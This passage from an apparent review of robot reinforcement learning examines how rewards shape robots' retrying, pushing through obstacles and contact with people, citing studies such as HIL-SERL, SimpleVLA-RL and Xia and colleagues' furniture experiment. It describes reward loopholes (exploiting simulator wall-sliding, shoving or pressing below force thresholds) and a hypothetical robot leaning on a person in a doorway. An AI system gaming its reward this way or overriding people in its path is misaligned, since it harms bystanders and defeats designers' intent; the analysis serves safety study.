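Human help was essential. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks that Luo and colleagues tested this way. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it inserted a memory module in 48 percent of trials and flipped an object in a pan every time, but it never mounted a car dashboard panel.

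After the policies had learned their tasks, people interfered with the robots as they worked. When someone forced the grippers open while two arms were passing an object between them, the robot picked the object up again and continued. It did the same when someone opened one or both of the grippers holding the dashboard panel. When people knocked a USB connector out of the gripper or left it badly placed there, the robot let go if necessary and took a better grip.

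Luo and colleagues present these tests as "qualitative results", with pictures and videos. The tests show that the policies could regrasp, but they do not show how reliably, because Luo and colleagues do not report how often people interfered or how often the robot recovered. There is therefore no success rate to compare with the 28 out of 38 in the tennis ball test.

The retry calculation helps explain why the policy grasps again. Mounting the dashboard panel takes 8.8 seconds on average, or 88 steps. With this task's discount factor of 0.97, starting again is worth about 7% of an immediate success, assuming the new attempt is certain to work. That is still more than zero, so regrasping is worthwhile unless the gripper penalties outweigh it. An episode can last 20 seconds, which leaves time for a second attempt.

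The robot also retried when nobody was interfering. If the pins of the dashboard panel jammed, it quickly lifted both arms to break the contact and then approached again. Luo and colleagues attribute such recoveries to the robot's own exploration during training. Human corrections may also have helped, since people were supposed to step in when the robot got stuck, and some of them could have shown it how to recover.

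How hard an arm pulls against a person's hand depends partly on software that the policy cannot change. In most of these tasks, the policy sends a new movement command ten times a second, and a conventional controller pulls the arm towards the resulting target like a damped spring. Luo and colleagues limited how far ahead of the arm that target can be, which also limits the force. If a person held the arm, it would pull against them only up to that limit, however high the expected reward for finishing the task. The limit does not apply to two fast tasks, flipping an object and whipping a block out of a tower, in which the policy commands forces directly.

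### Practising with a moved target without moving it

In another test, someone moved the motherboard while the arm was inserting a memory module, and the arm still got it into its slot. The robot had in effect practised for this, although its training procedure did not require anyone to move the board during an attempt.

At the start of each training episode for this task, the software placed the gripper at a random position within a range of 4 centimetres in each horizontal direction and turned it by a random angle within a range of 6 degrees. The policy then received the gripper's position relative to that starting point, rather than its position in the room. If T₀ is the gripper's starting pose and Tₜ its pose at time t, both in room coordinates, the policy receives

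T₀⁻¹Tₜ

which describes how far the gripper has moved and turned since the start. Its commands are also relative, to wherever the gripper is at that moment.

Suppose the slot is normally 10 centimetres to the right of the gripper. In one episode the gripper starts 2 centimetres further right, so the slot is 8 centimetres away. If the gripper instead started in its usual place and someone moved the board 2 centimetres to the left, the policy would receive the same position readings and nearly the same view from a camera on the wrist. Engineers can therefore train the arm for different target positions by varying where it starts, without moving the target.

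This also helps when the target moves mid-attempt. If someone moves the board 2 centimetres towards the gripper after it has travelled 5 centimetres from its usual starting place, the slot is now 3 centimetres away. The gripper was also 3 centimetres from the slot after travelling 5 in the earlier episode with an 8-centimetre start. The policy has already been trained from that distance, and it receives new images ten times a second, so it can steer the gripper to the slot's new position.

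The equivalence holds only within the range of the random starts, which was a few centimetres in most tasks. Luo and colleagues note that they did not randomize conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured surroundings. The equivalence also cannot explain every recovery. The two-arm handover task had no randomized starting pose, yet the policy regrasped the object after someone forced the grippers open. It more likely learned to do this by practising with its own failed grasps.

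### Does imitation produce the same recoveries?

Luo and colleagues compared their HIL-SERL policies with ones trained by imitation. In most tasks the imitation method was HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over when the robot performs badly and the robot learns to copy the person's corrections. Both kinds of policy trained for the same number of episodes with a similar amount of human help, but only the HIL-SERL policies also learned from the reward.

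The imitation-trained policies succeeded in 49.7 percent of trials on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 100 percent and took 5.4 seconds. Imitation succeeded 95 percent of the time at pressing a cable into a clip, but only 29 percent at inserting the memory module and 2 percent at fitting the timing belt. Corrections in mid-movement were impractical for the block-whipping and object-flipping tasks, so the imitation policies learned those from 50 and 200 demonstrations instead.

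According to Luo and colleagues, imitation rarely produces such robust recoveries because the robot doesn't learn from the results of its own actions. That is plausible, but they did not report forcing open the grippers of the imitation-trained robots. The success rates show that training with a reward made the arms more reliable at these tasks, but not how much of the improvement came from retrying. Engineers can also add a retry module to a robot trained by imitation, so regrasping alone doesn't show how a robot was trained.

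### A push in place of a grasp

In both systems, the robot retried with movements much like those it had used before. Reinforcement learning can also lead a robot to a method that nobody showed it, as happened with a vision-language-action model, a newer kind of robot controller. This large network takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cream cheese in the bowl", and outputs movements. It usually learns by copying demonstrations. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that recent projects have improved such models further with reinforcement learning in simulation, which reduces the need for more demonstrations.

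Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, did this with a model called OpenVLA-OFT. Their reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it does not, with nothing subtracted for time or contact. The training software lets the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt a score:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where R is the reward for that attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the software discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

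A late success earns the same reward as an early one if it comes within the step limit, which is as high as 800 steps for some tasks. In the retry formula, c is 0 and γ is 1, so the value of another attempt equals its probability of success, and giving up is never better than trying again while success is still possible.

During this training the model learned to complete tasks in ways its demonstrations did not show. Li, Zuo and colleagues call this "pushcut" and illustrate it by contrasting a push with a grasp. It is unsurprising because, if a task only requires an object to end up in a certain place, the reward is the same for sliding it there as for carrying it. When an attempt happens to succeed by pushing, training makes pushing more likely.

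The researchers encouraged the model to look for new methods, though they didn't plan the push. They had found that such models tend to settle on a narrow set of solutions because their demonstrations are so alike. During practice, they raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how often the model picks low-probability actions, from 1.0 to 1.6. At 1.6, an action that was 100 times less likely than the most likely one becomes about 18 times less likely. They also let each training update raise the probability of rare actions by more, and left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour.

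This freedom helped only once the model could already succeed occasionally. According to the *SimpleVLA-RL* preprint (2025), the model could not learn by reinforcement on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, until it had seen demonstrations, because its success rate was zero. After a single demonstration per task it succeeded 48.9 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 96.9 percent. The gains were smaller on real arms, where models trained entirely in simulation went from 17.5 to 38.5 percent on four tasks, with 50 trials of each.

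Pushcut was a new way to do a task, not a reaction to a person's interference, so it isn't evidence of resistance to control. It fits the skeptics' view that a simple reward can produce behaviour that seems inventive. But it also shows why a narrow reward is limited reassurance about safety. Li, Zuo and colleagues reward the result, whatever the method, so a successful push that also shoved a person's hand aside would earn the same reward of 1 as a careful grasp.

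## Robots that push furniture aside when contact costs nothing

In 2019, Xia and colleagues tested how much a penalty for contact changes the behaviour of robots crossing furnished rooms. They trained the same simulated robots with the same algorithms in the same rooms, and changed only the size of the penalty. Many of the comparisons between walking or grasping robots also changed something else, such as the command or the learning method. Xia and colleagues' robots are simple by current standards, but the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the reward.

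### A simulator with furniture that moves

Earlier simulators built from scans of real buildings treated each building as one rigid shape, so a robot could bump into a chair but never move it. Xia and colleagues replaced the chairs, desks, doors, sofas and tables in 106 scanned scenes with nearly 2,000 separate models that slide or swing when pushed. At the start of every episode, the software also placed ten smaller objects, such as baskets, shoes, pots and toys, at random on the floor. These objects had their real weights. All the furniture had the same friction and the same density, so its weight depended only on its volume.

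The researchers trained two robots. TurtleBot is a small wheeled base, and Fetch is a larger, stronger machine with an arm, but both pushed things mainly with their bodies. The policy set the wheel speeds ten times a second. It received the goal's position, the robot's own speed, a low-resolution depth image and a second image that labelled objects by class. It also received the next ten waypoints, 20 centimetres apart, on the shortest route to the goal. That route ignored movable objects, so it could lead straight through a chair, and a robot that pushed the chair was following the route it had been given.

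Xia and colleagues used three standard learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps using fresh experience. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC) reuse stored experience and learn to estimate future reward, much as the grasping arms' Q-function did. SAC also favours varied actions. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and penalty three times from different random starting points. They trained the robots in eight scenes and tested them in those eight plus two new ones.

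At each time step the reward was

R = S + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − kC

where S is 10 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance left to the goal in metres, measured along the shortest route around the walls. C is 1 if the robot is touching an object and 0 if it is not. The penalty k was 0, 0.1 or 1.

### Scoring the route and the disturbance

A robot can cross a room quickly by pushing furniture aside, so Xia and colleagues scored the route and the disturbance separately. The path score is 0 if the robot never arrives. Otherwise, it is the length of the shortest possible route, ignoring movable objects, divided by the distance the robot travelled.

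The effort score is the average of two fractions:

E = ½ [ m₀l₀ / (m₀l₀ + Σmᵢlᵢ) + TG / (TG + ΣFₜ) ]

The first fraction is the robot's mass times the distance it travelled, m₀l₀, divided by the sum of that product for the robot and everything it moved. The second is the robot's weight G, added up over T time steps, divided by that total plus all the force Fₜ that the robot applied to objects. A robot that disturbs nothing scores 1.

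For example, a 10-kilogram robot might travel 8 metres in 200 steps and push a 5-kilogram chair 0.8 metres along the way, with a force of 20 newtons for 20 steps. The first fraction is 80/84, or 0.95, and the second is about 0.98, so the effort score is 0.97. If the route was the shortest possible, the path score is 1. A robot that goes around the chair and travels 10 metres gets 0.8 for its path and 1 for effort. A robot that stops at the chair and stays there gets 0 for its path but 1 for effort.

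The effort score therefore can't distinguish a careful robot from one that has given up, so Xia and colleagues combine the two scores in a weighted average. They report how the robots' ranking changes as the weight shifts from one score to the other.

### From pushing chairs to avoiding cups

With no contact penalty, the robots followed the shortest route and pushed aside the movable objects in their way. With a penalty of 0.1, the Fetch robots kept almost the same path score and disturbed the objects less, so some of their earlier contacts had evidently barely improved that score. With a penalty of 1, they had the best effort scores, but their path scores dropped sharply because they made long detours and sometimes failed to reach the goal when something blocked the way.

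For TurtleBot, SAC with a penalty of 0.1 gave the best combined score except when only effort counted. In a set of TurtleBot routes learned with DDPG, the robot trained without a penalty left the shortest route only for large objects such as sofas. With a penalty of 0.1, it also avoided medium-sized objects such as baskets, and with a penalty of 1, it steered around cups.

TurtleBot is too weak to move sofas. Pressing against one brought no progress and no reward, so the robot learned to go around sofas and large tables even when contact carried no penalty. It recognised them from an image that labelled objects by class. Fetch, which can move small tables and sofas, learned to push more. The two robots had the same reward, and they behaved differently because of what each could move.

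This fits the skeptics' argument well. If these robots had a general drive to overcome obstacles, we would expect to see it at the sofa, the hardest obstacle to move. Unlike ANYmal's training, which mostly left out blockages that never give way, this training included many of them, and the robots learned not to push where pushing did not work.

However, what the robots learned depended on the type of object. If a person braced a chair with both hands, it would be as immovable as a sofa, but its label would still be "chair", and chairs had usually moved. A TurtleBot trained without a penalty would probably push it. This is a guess based on the robot's inputs and training, because Xia and colleagues put no people in their scenes.

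The behaviour carried over to the two new scenes, where the combined scores did not differ significantly from those in the training scenes (p = 0.171). Xia and colleagues conclude that the robots did equally well in both sets of scenes. But with only two new scenes, the test could easily have missed a difference, and the waypoints had already given the robots much of the information they needed about an unfamiliar building.

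### Push, detour or stop

A short calculation shows why the three penalties had such different effects. Suppose a chair blocks an 8-metre route to the goal at the halfway point, and the robot needs 20 time steps of contact, or two seconds, to push the chair clear. The calculation ignores discounting at first.

A robot that pushes through earns 8 points for progress and 10 for arriving, and loses k for each step of contact. Its return is 18 − 20k. A robot that stops at the chair keeps the 4 points it has already earned. If there is no way around, pushing is better as long as

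18 − 20k > 4

which means as long as k is below 0.7. With no penalty, pushing returns 18, and with a penalty of 0.1 it returns 16. With a penalty of 1 it returns −2, which is worse than never leaving the start.

Pushing is worthwhile if k times the number of contact steps is less than 10 plus the distance still to go. With 4 metres left, a robot with a penalty of 0.1 can push for up to 14 seconds before stopping would have been better. With a penalty of 1, the limit is 1.4 seconds. Some of the robots that never arrived may have learned that clearing a blocked route was not worth the contact penalty.

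If there is a way around the chair, the progress term makes the detour free. Each step adds the distance before the step minus the distance after it:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) = d₀ − dₜ

All the distances in between cancel. A robot that backs away from the goal by a metre loses a point, but it gets the point back when it covers that metre again. A detour of any length therefore still earns 18 points, but later. Without discounting, pushing and detouring earn the same total when k is 0, and any penalty above 0 makes the detour better.

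But the robots trained with a penalty of 0.1 still pushed some things, so their training must have favored faster arrival, probably through discounting. Stanford's example settings for a later version of the simulator use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, with the same 10 points for arrival and contact penalty of 0.1. An earlier example file from Stanford also subtracts 0.01 for every step.

If the 2019 robots had the same discount factor and no penalty per step, pushing through would be worth about 6.2 − 18.2k, measured from the moment the robot reaches the chair. The table compares this with the alternatives.

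| Alternative to pushing | Return from the chair onwards, without discounting | Return with a discount factor of 0.99 | Penalty k above which it beats pushing, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour that adds 1 m | 14 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| Detour that adds 2 m | 14 | 4.3 | 0.11 |
| Detour that adds 4 m | 14 | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| Stopping at the chair | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

These figures rest on several assumptions. The robot moves at 0.4 metres per second, even while pushing, and a detour spreads its remaining progress evenly over the extra time. The chair always gives way after 20 steps, and the robot touches nothing else. The robot arrives before the time limit, and stopping a few centimetres short of the goal doesn't matter. The distance to the goal is calculated without treating movable objects as obstacles, as in Stanford's later example settings.

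On these assumptions, a robot with a penalty of 0.1 does better to go around the chair if the detour adds one metre, does about equally well either way at two, and does better to push at four. This would explain why the middle setting worked so well. The robot avoids contact when the detour is short and pushes when it is long, so it disturbs the furniture less and hardly lengthens its route.

If a sofa blocks the only route and the contact penalty is 0, TurtleBot neither gains nor loses reward by pushing against it, so its reward gives it no reason to stop before time runs out. With a penalty of 0.1, ten seconds of useless pushing would add up to a penalty as large as the reward for arriving.

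### The vase in the robot's path

Three years earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had described the same problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using an imaginary robot. Its task is to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, they write, "it will probably knock over the vase."

Their reason is that a reward based on only one feature of the room implicitly gives no weight to the others. A robot trained on it may therefore cause a lot of disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. In the chair example, pushing instead of walking a metre further gains the robot about one discounted point, and without a penalty, nothing offsets that gain. The robots trained with k at 0 behaved as the vase example predicts, though the furniture was simulated.

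An engineer can subtract points when a robot knocks over a vase. Amodei and colleagues object that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and that nobody can list every such hazard. Xia and colleagues used a broader penalty that applies to objects in general. It is also cruder, because it depends on how long the robot touches an object and not on what happens to the object. With k at 0.1, the robot loses 2 points for nudging a chair aside for two seconds but only 0.1 for toppling a vase in a single step.

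*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) offers a better way to separate the two cases. It classifies side effects by properties such as severity, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether the robot could have avoided them and still done its task. Moving a chair is reversible, and it is also unavoidable if the chair blocks the only route, whereas breaking a vase is irreversible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) made irreversibility the basis of a small simulated test modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can't get it out.

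Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising change in general. The simplest version compares the room with its starting state and subtracts points for any difference. They warn that a robot with this reward would resist changes from any source, including people. If someone moved a chair to sit down, the robot would lose points until the chair was back in place, so training would favour putting it back or getting in the person's way.

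Nobody trained the furniture-pushing robots like this, but a reward meant to make a robot careful could lead it to work against people. That would be closer to resistance to control than anything ANYmal or the grasping arms did. The skeptics would be right that a narrow reward had produced the behaviour, but the robot would still be hindering a person who was trying to sit down.

Amodei and colleagues suggest instead comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then lose no points when the person moves the chair, because the person would have moved it anyway. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly goes passive while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

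### Robots trained to clear their path

Some robots are meant to move obstacles out of their way. Roboticists call this navigation among movable obstacles and have studied it since the 1980s. The usual reason for it, given in *Manipulation Feasible Navigation Among Movable Obstacles with Discrete Contact Pushing* (2026), is that a robot that treats every object as a wall may have to take a much longer route or never reach its goal. The robots with a penalty of 1 had the same problem.

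In *Local Path Planning among Pushable Objects based on Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Modugno and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation to push boxes out of narrow passages, then ran it on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. They point out that Xia and colleagues had dealt with collisions but had not trained robots to plan their pushes. Even so, their reward looks similar to Xia's. The robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 0.1 for each step of contact with a box, the same penalty as the middle setting in the furniture experiment. The big difference is that it loses a full point for each time step. Leaving smaller terms aside, a detour that takes three extra steps loses the robot 3 points, while 20 steps of contact lose it only 2, so it has a strong incentive to push.

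Yang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Navigation Among Movable Obstacles using a Mobile Manipulator*, went further and rewarded contact. They trained a simulated Fetch robot to push boxes of 5 to 30 kilograms aside with its arm. One policy chooses where and how to push, and a second moves the arm and the wheels. The second policy earns 1.5 points for each step that the end of the arm touches the box, and loses 100 if the robot's base touches it. The first policy earns 100 points for each step that the box is well clear of the path, and loses 100 if the box or the robot hits a wall.

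With six boxes in the way, this robot reached its goal in 85 percent of trials on one map and 93 percent on another. A robot that only avoided collisions did so in 52 and 80 percent. With two boxes, the gap was much smaller, at 97 against 92 percent on the first map. Every box in these tests was movable, which favours the robot that pushes.

A hand-written rule controls when Fetch pushes. It starts the pushing policies when a box within 1.5 metres obstructs the path, and returns the robot to its route once the box is clear. To someone watching, the robot would seem determined to get the box out of its way, although it would leave the same box alone if the box were slightly to one side of the path.

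Real robots can save a lot of time by pushing obstacles aside. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Navigation for Legged Manipulators with Learned Arm-Pushing Controller*, mounted an arm on a Unitree B2, a large four-legged robot. The robot crossed a cluttered area in 58 seconds on average when it pushed boxes aside and 114 seconds when it went around them, a route about twice as long. When the researchers steered the robot by remote control and tried to shove the boxes with its body, it got stuck between them. Under their reward, the arm loses points for touching a box while it moves into position, then earns points for pushing the box towards its target without tipping it over.

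In a fourth project, touching obstacles also gives the robot information. In *PROBE*, Ramesh, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a Go1 to cross a corridor without cameras. The navigation reward penalizes distance, elapsed time, coming close to the walls and turning too far from the starting direction, but it has no penalty for touching boxes. As the robot bumps into things, a separate network uses its joint readings to estimate the boxes' positions and sizes and whether they can move.

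| Work | Contact with a movable object | Other contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 0, −0.1 or −1 per step | No separate penalty |
| Yao and colleagues | −0.1 per step | −0.2 for walls |
| Yang and colleagues | +1.5 per step with the arm, −100 with the base | −100 if the box or the base hits a wall |
| Bi and colleagues | −5 while the arm moves into position, then pushing is rewarded | No separate penalty |
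| Ramesh and colleagues | No penalty | Penalty for coming close to walls |

The points are on different scales, so the numbers can only be compared within a row. But the signs alone show that the same behavior, pushing a box, can be a fault, a tolerated drawback or the purpose of the training.

*Bench-Push* (Zhong, Caro and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of standard tests for such robots, with scores adapted from those of Xia and colleagues. In its maze, the reward again combines progress, arrival and a penalty for collisions. The trained policies had broadly similar scores on a real TurtleBot3 and in simulation, although each real setting had only three trials. The robot drives forward at a constant speed and the policy only steers, so the robot can't stop in front of a box, however large the penalty. Its persistence is therefore partly built into the controls.

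To know when to push, a robot must also know what is movable. Bi and colleagues give their robot a map of the area in advance and treat any obstacle that is not on the map as movable. Taken literally, this rule would include a person standing in the corridor. This did not come up in their experiments, where a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the boxes. *SPAR* (2026), a method for choosing which objects to push and from which side, ends a push early if the object stalls or if the robot runs into a wall or another object. This rule is not specific to people, but it would help if a person held the box in place, because the box would stall and the push would end.

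## Contact costs that a robot can get around or that change too much

The contact penalty in the furniture experiment subtracted the same amount for every step of touching, however hard the robot pushed. Such a rule discourages long contact but not forceful contact. Engineers who write more detailed penalties have to guess how else a robot might keep its score up. If they guess wrong, the robot may find a way to push that is penalized less, or become so cautious that it stops doing its job.

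### Two penalties for the same touch

*Perceptive Pedipulation with Local Obstacle Avoidance* describes an ANYmal that uses its right front foot as a hand while it stands and walks on the other three. An operator sets a target position for the foot, and the robot detects obstacles from a map of the heights around it. It trained in simulation among boxes weighing 10 to 30 kilograms. The designers made the boxes movable because a robot trained only with fixed boxes would not learn to push things when someone wanted it to. But this also meant the robot could shove a box aside when pushing was unwanted.

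The main reward is 14 × exp(−d/0.8), where d is the distance in metres from the foot to its target. It is 14 at the target and about 7.5 when the foot is half a metre away. If a box keeps the foot half a metre away, the robot can gain about 6.5 per step by getting rid of the box.

To prevent this, the designers penalize both contact itself and its force. They argue that the robot could get around a force penalty alone by pushing an obstacle very gently to collect the larger tracking reward, and a contact penalty alone by giving the obstacle one short, hard shove. It could also push with its hips, where contact is penalized less than at the foot, so they apply both penalties to the legs as well.

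The paper presents these strategies as things the policy could learn. It reports no robot that used them and no comparison with one of the penalties removed. The researchers tuned the weights by hand, retraining after each look at the robot's behaviour, so they may have seen similar behaviour along the way.

The table gives the weights. The last column is a rough estimate of the penalty for a push, counting the weights as points per second and assuming that a 10-kilogram box takes about 50 newtons to slide.

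| Part of the robot | Penalty for touching an obstacle | Penalty per newton | Cost of pushing for 1 s at 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working foot, contact switch off | 80 | 40 | 2,080 |
| Working foot, contact switch on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other three feet | 20 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Hips and knees | 40 | 0.2 | 50 |

In training, each target stayed in place for six seconds. A robot that spent one second clearing the box would have five seconds left at the target, worth about 33 points. Pushing the box with the working foot would lose far more points than that. Pushing with a hip would lose only 10 points from the force penalty, leaving a net gain, but the penalty for touching raises the loss to 50 points, more than the robot would earn at the target.

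The short shove is harder to rule out. If a penalty is proportional to force and added up over time, pushing ten times as hard for a tenth as long gives the same total penalty. Sending the box half a metre with a shove lasting a tenth of a second takes an average of about 270 newtons. On paper, a robot that did this with its hip would lose about 5 points for force and 4 for contact, much less than it would gain. Other terms probably discourage it, since fast joint movements reduce the reward, and the episode ends with a heavy penalty if the trunk touches anything with more than one newton of force. A penalty that grew with the square of the force would discourage hard shoves more directly.

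In simulated tests with the switch off, the foot went around a box in its path, or over it if the box was low enough. When the target path ran too deep into a box, the foot stayed on one side. The designers think it stayed there because going around would have lowered the tracking reward at first. Caution also made the foot slightly less accurate in open space, where the average error was 5.7 centimetres with the switch off and 4.7 with it on.

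Among four closely spaced boxes, the robot stopped turning its body and reached behind its back instead, and the rear of its trunk bumped lightly into things. There is no obstacle penalty specific to the trunk, only a small general penalty for light contact. This was the closest the robot came in the tests to the gentle pushing that the designers feared, though the lack of room may also explain the bumping.

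### When a collision costs only time

Some designs have no contact penalty and rely instead on the time a robot loses when it bumps into something. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works. They trained a single navigation policy, RING, on a million randomly generated robot bodies in simulated houses. The policy learned first by imitating planned routes that kept clear of obstacles, then by reinforcement learning. The reward was 10 for finding the requested object, plus a reward when the robot got closer to it than ever before, minus 0.01 for every step.

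In this simulator, a robot that hits something stays where it is. A collision therefore wastes a step, which reduces the reward by 0.01 and delays everything else. With only this penalty, the robots completed 46.90 percent of test episodes without a collision. Eftekhar and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.1 per collision, which raised the total penalty for a blocked step from 0.01 to 0.11. The collision rate fell from 7.77 to 4.03 percent, and collision-free episodes rose to 60.57 percent. The success rate hardly changed, from 67.62 to 66.33 percent.

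That is a much better trade-off than the highest penalty produced in the furniture experiment, but about four in ten episodes still included a collision. Eftekhar and colleagues suggest that many of these may involve objects that never come into the camera's view. A penalty can't teach a robot to avoid objects it can't detect. Giving the policy the size of the robot's body did not help.

RING also shows a simple kind of persistence. One simulated robot with a tall body but a low camera tried to drive under a bed, hit the frame and then went around. The planned routes contained no such behaviour, so the robot learned it through reinforcement learning. Continuing to push against the bed would have reduced its reward by 0.01 per step and gained nothing.

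Lost time deters a robot from contact only if contact slows it down. Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator, has a setting called sliding, which lets a robot that hits a wall glide along it instead of stopping. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) found that trained robots used sliding to cut corners around obstacles, through space that a real robot could not enter. Some of their paths were shorter than the shortest possible real route.

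Researchers have observed this behavior, whereas the shoves were only a worry for ANYmal's designers. Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room into the simulator and ran nine navigation models both there and on a real wheeled robot. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute the gap largely to sliding in the simulator, since the real robot stops when it hits a wall. After they adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

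Sliding along walls is still on by default, as Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) note in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* Their simulated robots had to find the place shown in a photograph. The reward was 10 for success, plus progress towards the goal, minus 0.01 per step, with no term for contact. One design succeeded in 83.6 percent of episodes when trained and tested with sliding on, but in only 31.7 percent when trained and tested with it off. The success rate of a larger model, which had first learned to compare images, fell only from 90.5 to 81.7 percent. With sliding off, robots that hit a wall often got stuck and had to turn to free themselves.

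The reward formula was the same in both conditions, and only the behaviour of the walls differed.

### A penalty for standing still

A robot penalised for touching things can protect its score by staying still, so some designers penalise staying still too. In *X-NavDP*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a navigation policy that had learned by imitation, on three simulated robots, one with wheels, one with four legs and one humanoid. The robot loses reward for colliding and for moving less than 20 centimetres in six seconds. The episode ends after 12 seconds without movement, but not after a collision.

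The progress term already discourages waiting. The robot loses 0.45 points, before scaling, for every three seconds in which it gets no closer to its goal. The designers made an exception for a robot that turns by more than 20 degrees in that time, since it may be looking for a way out. A robot could avoid this deduction by spinning on the spot, but the immobility penalty would still apply. Stopping at the goal is safe because the robot only has to stay there for four seconds.

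The collision penalty also misses some contact. It applies only when the contact force exceeds 6.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a 660-gram object, or jumps by more than 2 newtons, so a robot can press steadily without penalty if the force builds up slowly and stays below 6.5 newtons. ANYmal's designers set their threshold at a thousandth of a newton, just to filter out numerical errors.

Repeated collisions also become cheaper. If the robot hits something within a metre of its previous collision, the penalty is multiplied by 0.9, and again for each further repetition. By the seventh repetition it is less than half the original. If the first collision costs P, the total for bumping into the same place over and over is at most

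P(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10P

for collisions of equal force, however long it goes on. A likely reason for the discount is that a robot working its way out of a tight corner will touch the walls more than once, and full penalties might teach it not to try.

The new policy succeeded in 84.28 percent of simulated episodes, up from 61.20 percent before reinforcement learning. It learned to back out of dead ends and take long detours. The published comparisons changed other parts of the method, so how much the immobility penalty contributed is unknown. The training software also sometimes reversed the robot's planned path or mixed in a path that ignored the goal, so that the robot would try moving backwards and sideways. In a comparison on a smaller set of training scenes, success was 80.48 percent with both techniques and 6.23 percent with neither, which shows that the reward alone was not enough.

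### Ending the episode at the first collision

A stricter rule is to end the training episode as soon as the robot hits something. This resembles real life, where a crash may well end the job, but it can backfire. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a goal behind two pillars that it could not detect. The pillars were always in nearly the same place, so the arm could learn their rough positions by trial and error. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, a policy with an ordinary collision penalty ended up colliding in 100 percent of its training episodes.

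Hao calls this a failure to learn and does not explain the cause, but there are at least two possibilities. Every straight line from the start to a goal passes through a pillar, so an untrained arm that heads for the goal may crash every time and never discover that reaching it earns reward. The arm also loses reward at every step until it arrives, so crashing early to stop the losses may leave it better off than continuing. That second possibility belongs with the section on interruption.

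In the main experiments, Hao let the episode continue after a collision. The pillars were not solid, so the arm could pass through them with a penalty of 0.2 per step. This kept training going, but Hao acknowledges that it also meant the arm lost little reward by hitting a pillar.

The arm learned to avoid the pillars, but only narrowly, with its closest approach averaging 9.6 millimetres. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm misses by a millimetre or by ten centimetres, and each extra step reduces the reward, so the shortest path that avoids contact gets the highest reward. When Hao tested the arm with thicker pillars than it had trained with, it hit them most of the time.

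Hao tried two remedies. One was to make the collision penalty 25 or 50 times larger. The other was to charge for being close. If the clearance c is less than 8 centimetres, the arm loses

1.5 × ((8 − c)/8)²

per step for each pillar. That is about 1.15 at one centimetre, 23 times the cost of an extra step, and it falls to zero at eight.

| Reward | Closest approach | Reaches goal without collision, pillars as in training (3 cm radius) | The same, thickest pillars (5.5 cm radius) |
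|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus charge for closeness | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the penalty by 25 changed almost nothing, and multiplying it by 50 helped in only a few training runs. The penalty for closeness worked in all 30 runs, though it made the arm's path about 19 percent longer. It also has to be the right size, because when Hao doubled it, the arm hardly ever collided but in three of ten training runs never learned to reach the goal.

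These results come from one simulated task with imaginary pillars, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a real arm. The reasoning should still apply, because it depends only on the penalty being zero everywhere outside the obstacle.

### What these penalties mean for a person in the way

None of these rewards has a term for people. ANYmal's height map represents a person's leg as a raised patch of ground, as it does a box. The robot trained only with boxes that did not move by themselves, but it drew its foot back when an obstacle approached from the front and returned to the target once the obstacle had gone. It would probably draw back from a shin too. With the contact switch on, it would probably push the shin, as it pushed boxes. The map's cells are 10 centimetres wide and the robot ignores very small obstacles as sensor errors, so it might not register a hand.

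RING and X-NavDP use colour cameras, so a person would appear in their images. But if the penalty for hitting a person is the same as for hitting a sofa, training doesn't teach the policy to treat them differently. Detecting an obstacle also doesn't ensure that a robot will avoid it. Hao also trained arms that received the exact positions of the pillars. Without the penalty for closeness, they collided with pillars of the familiar size in 13.5 percent of episodes, which was no better than the arms that could not detect the pillars.

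Suppose someone stands in a doorway for ten seconds, blocking a robot trained with X-NavDP's reward. If the robot waits, it incurs the immobility penalty, but if it leans on the person with a slowly increasing force of up to 6 newtons, it incurs no collision penalty, and it also earns reward for progress if the person steps aside. This is inferred from the formula, and the robot might never discover this option in training. If it did, the person would feel a machine trying to push past and would be hard to convince that it had no such intention.

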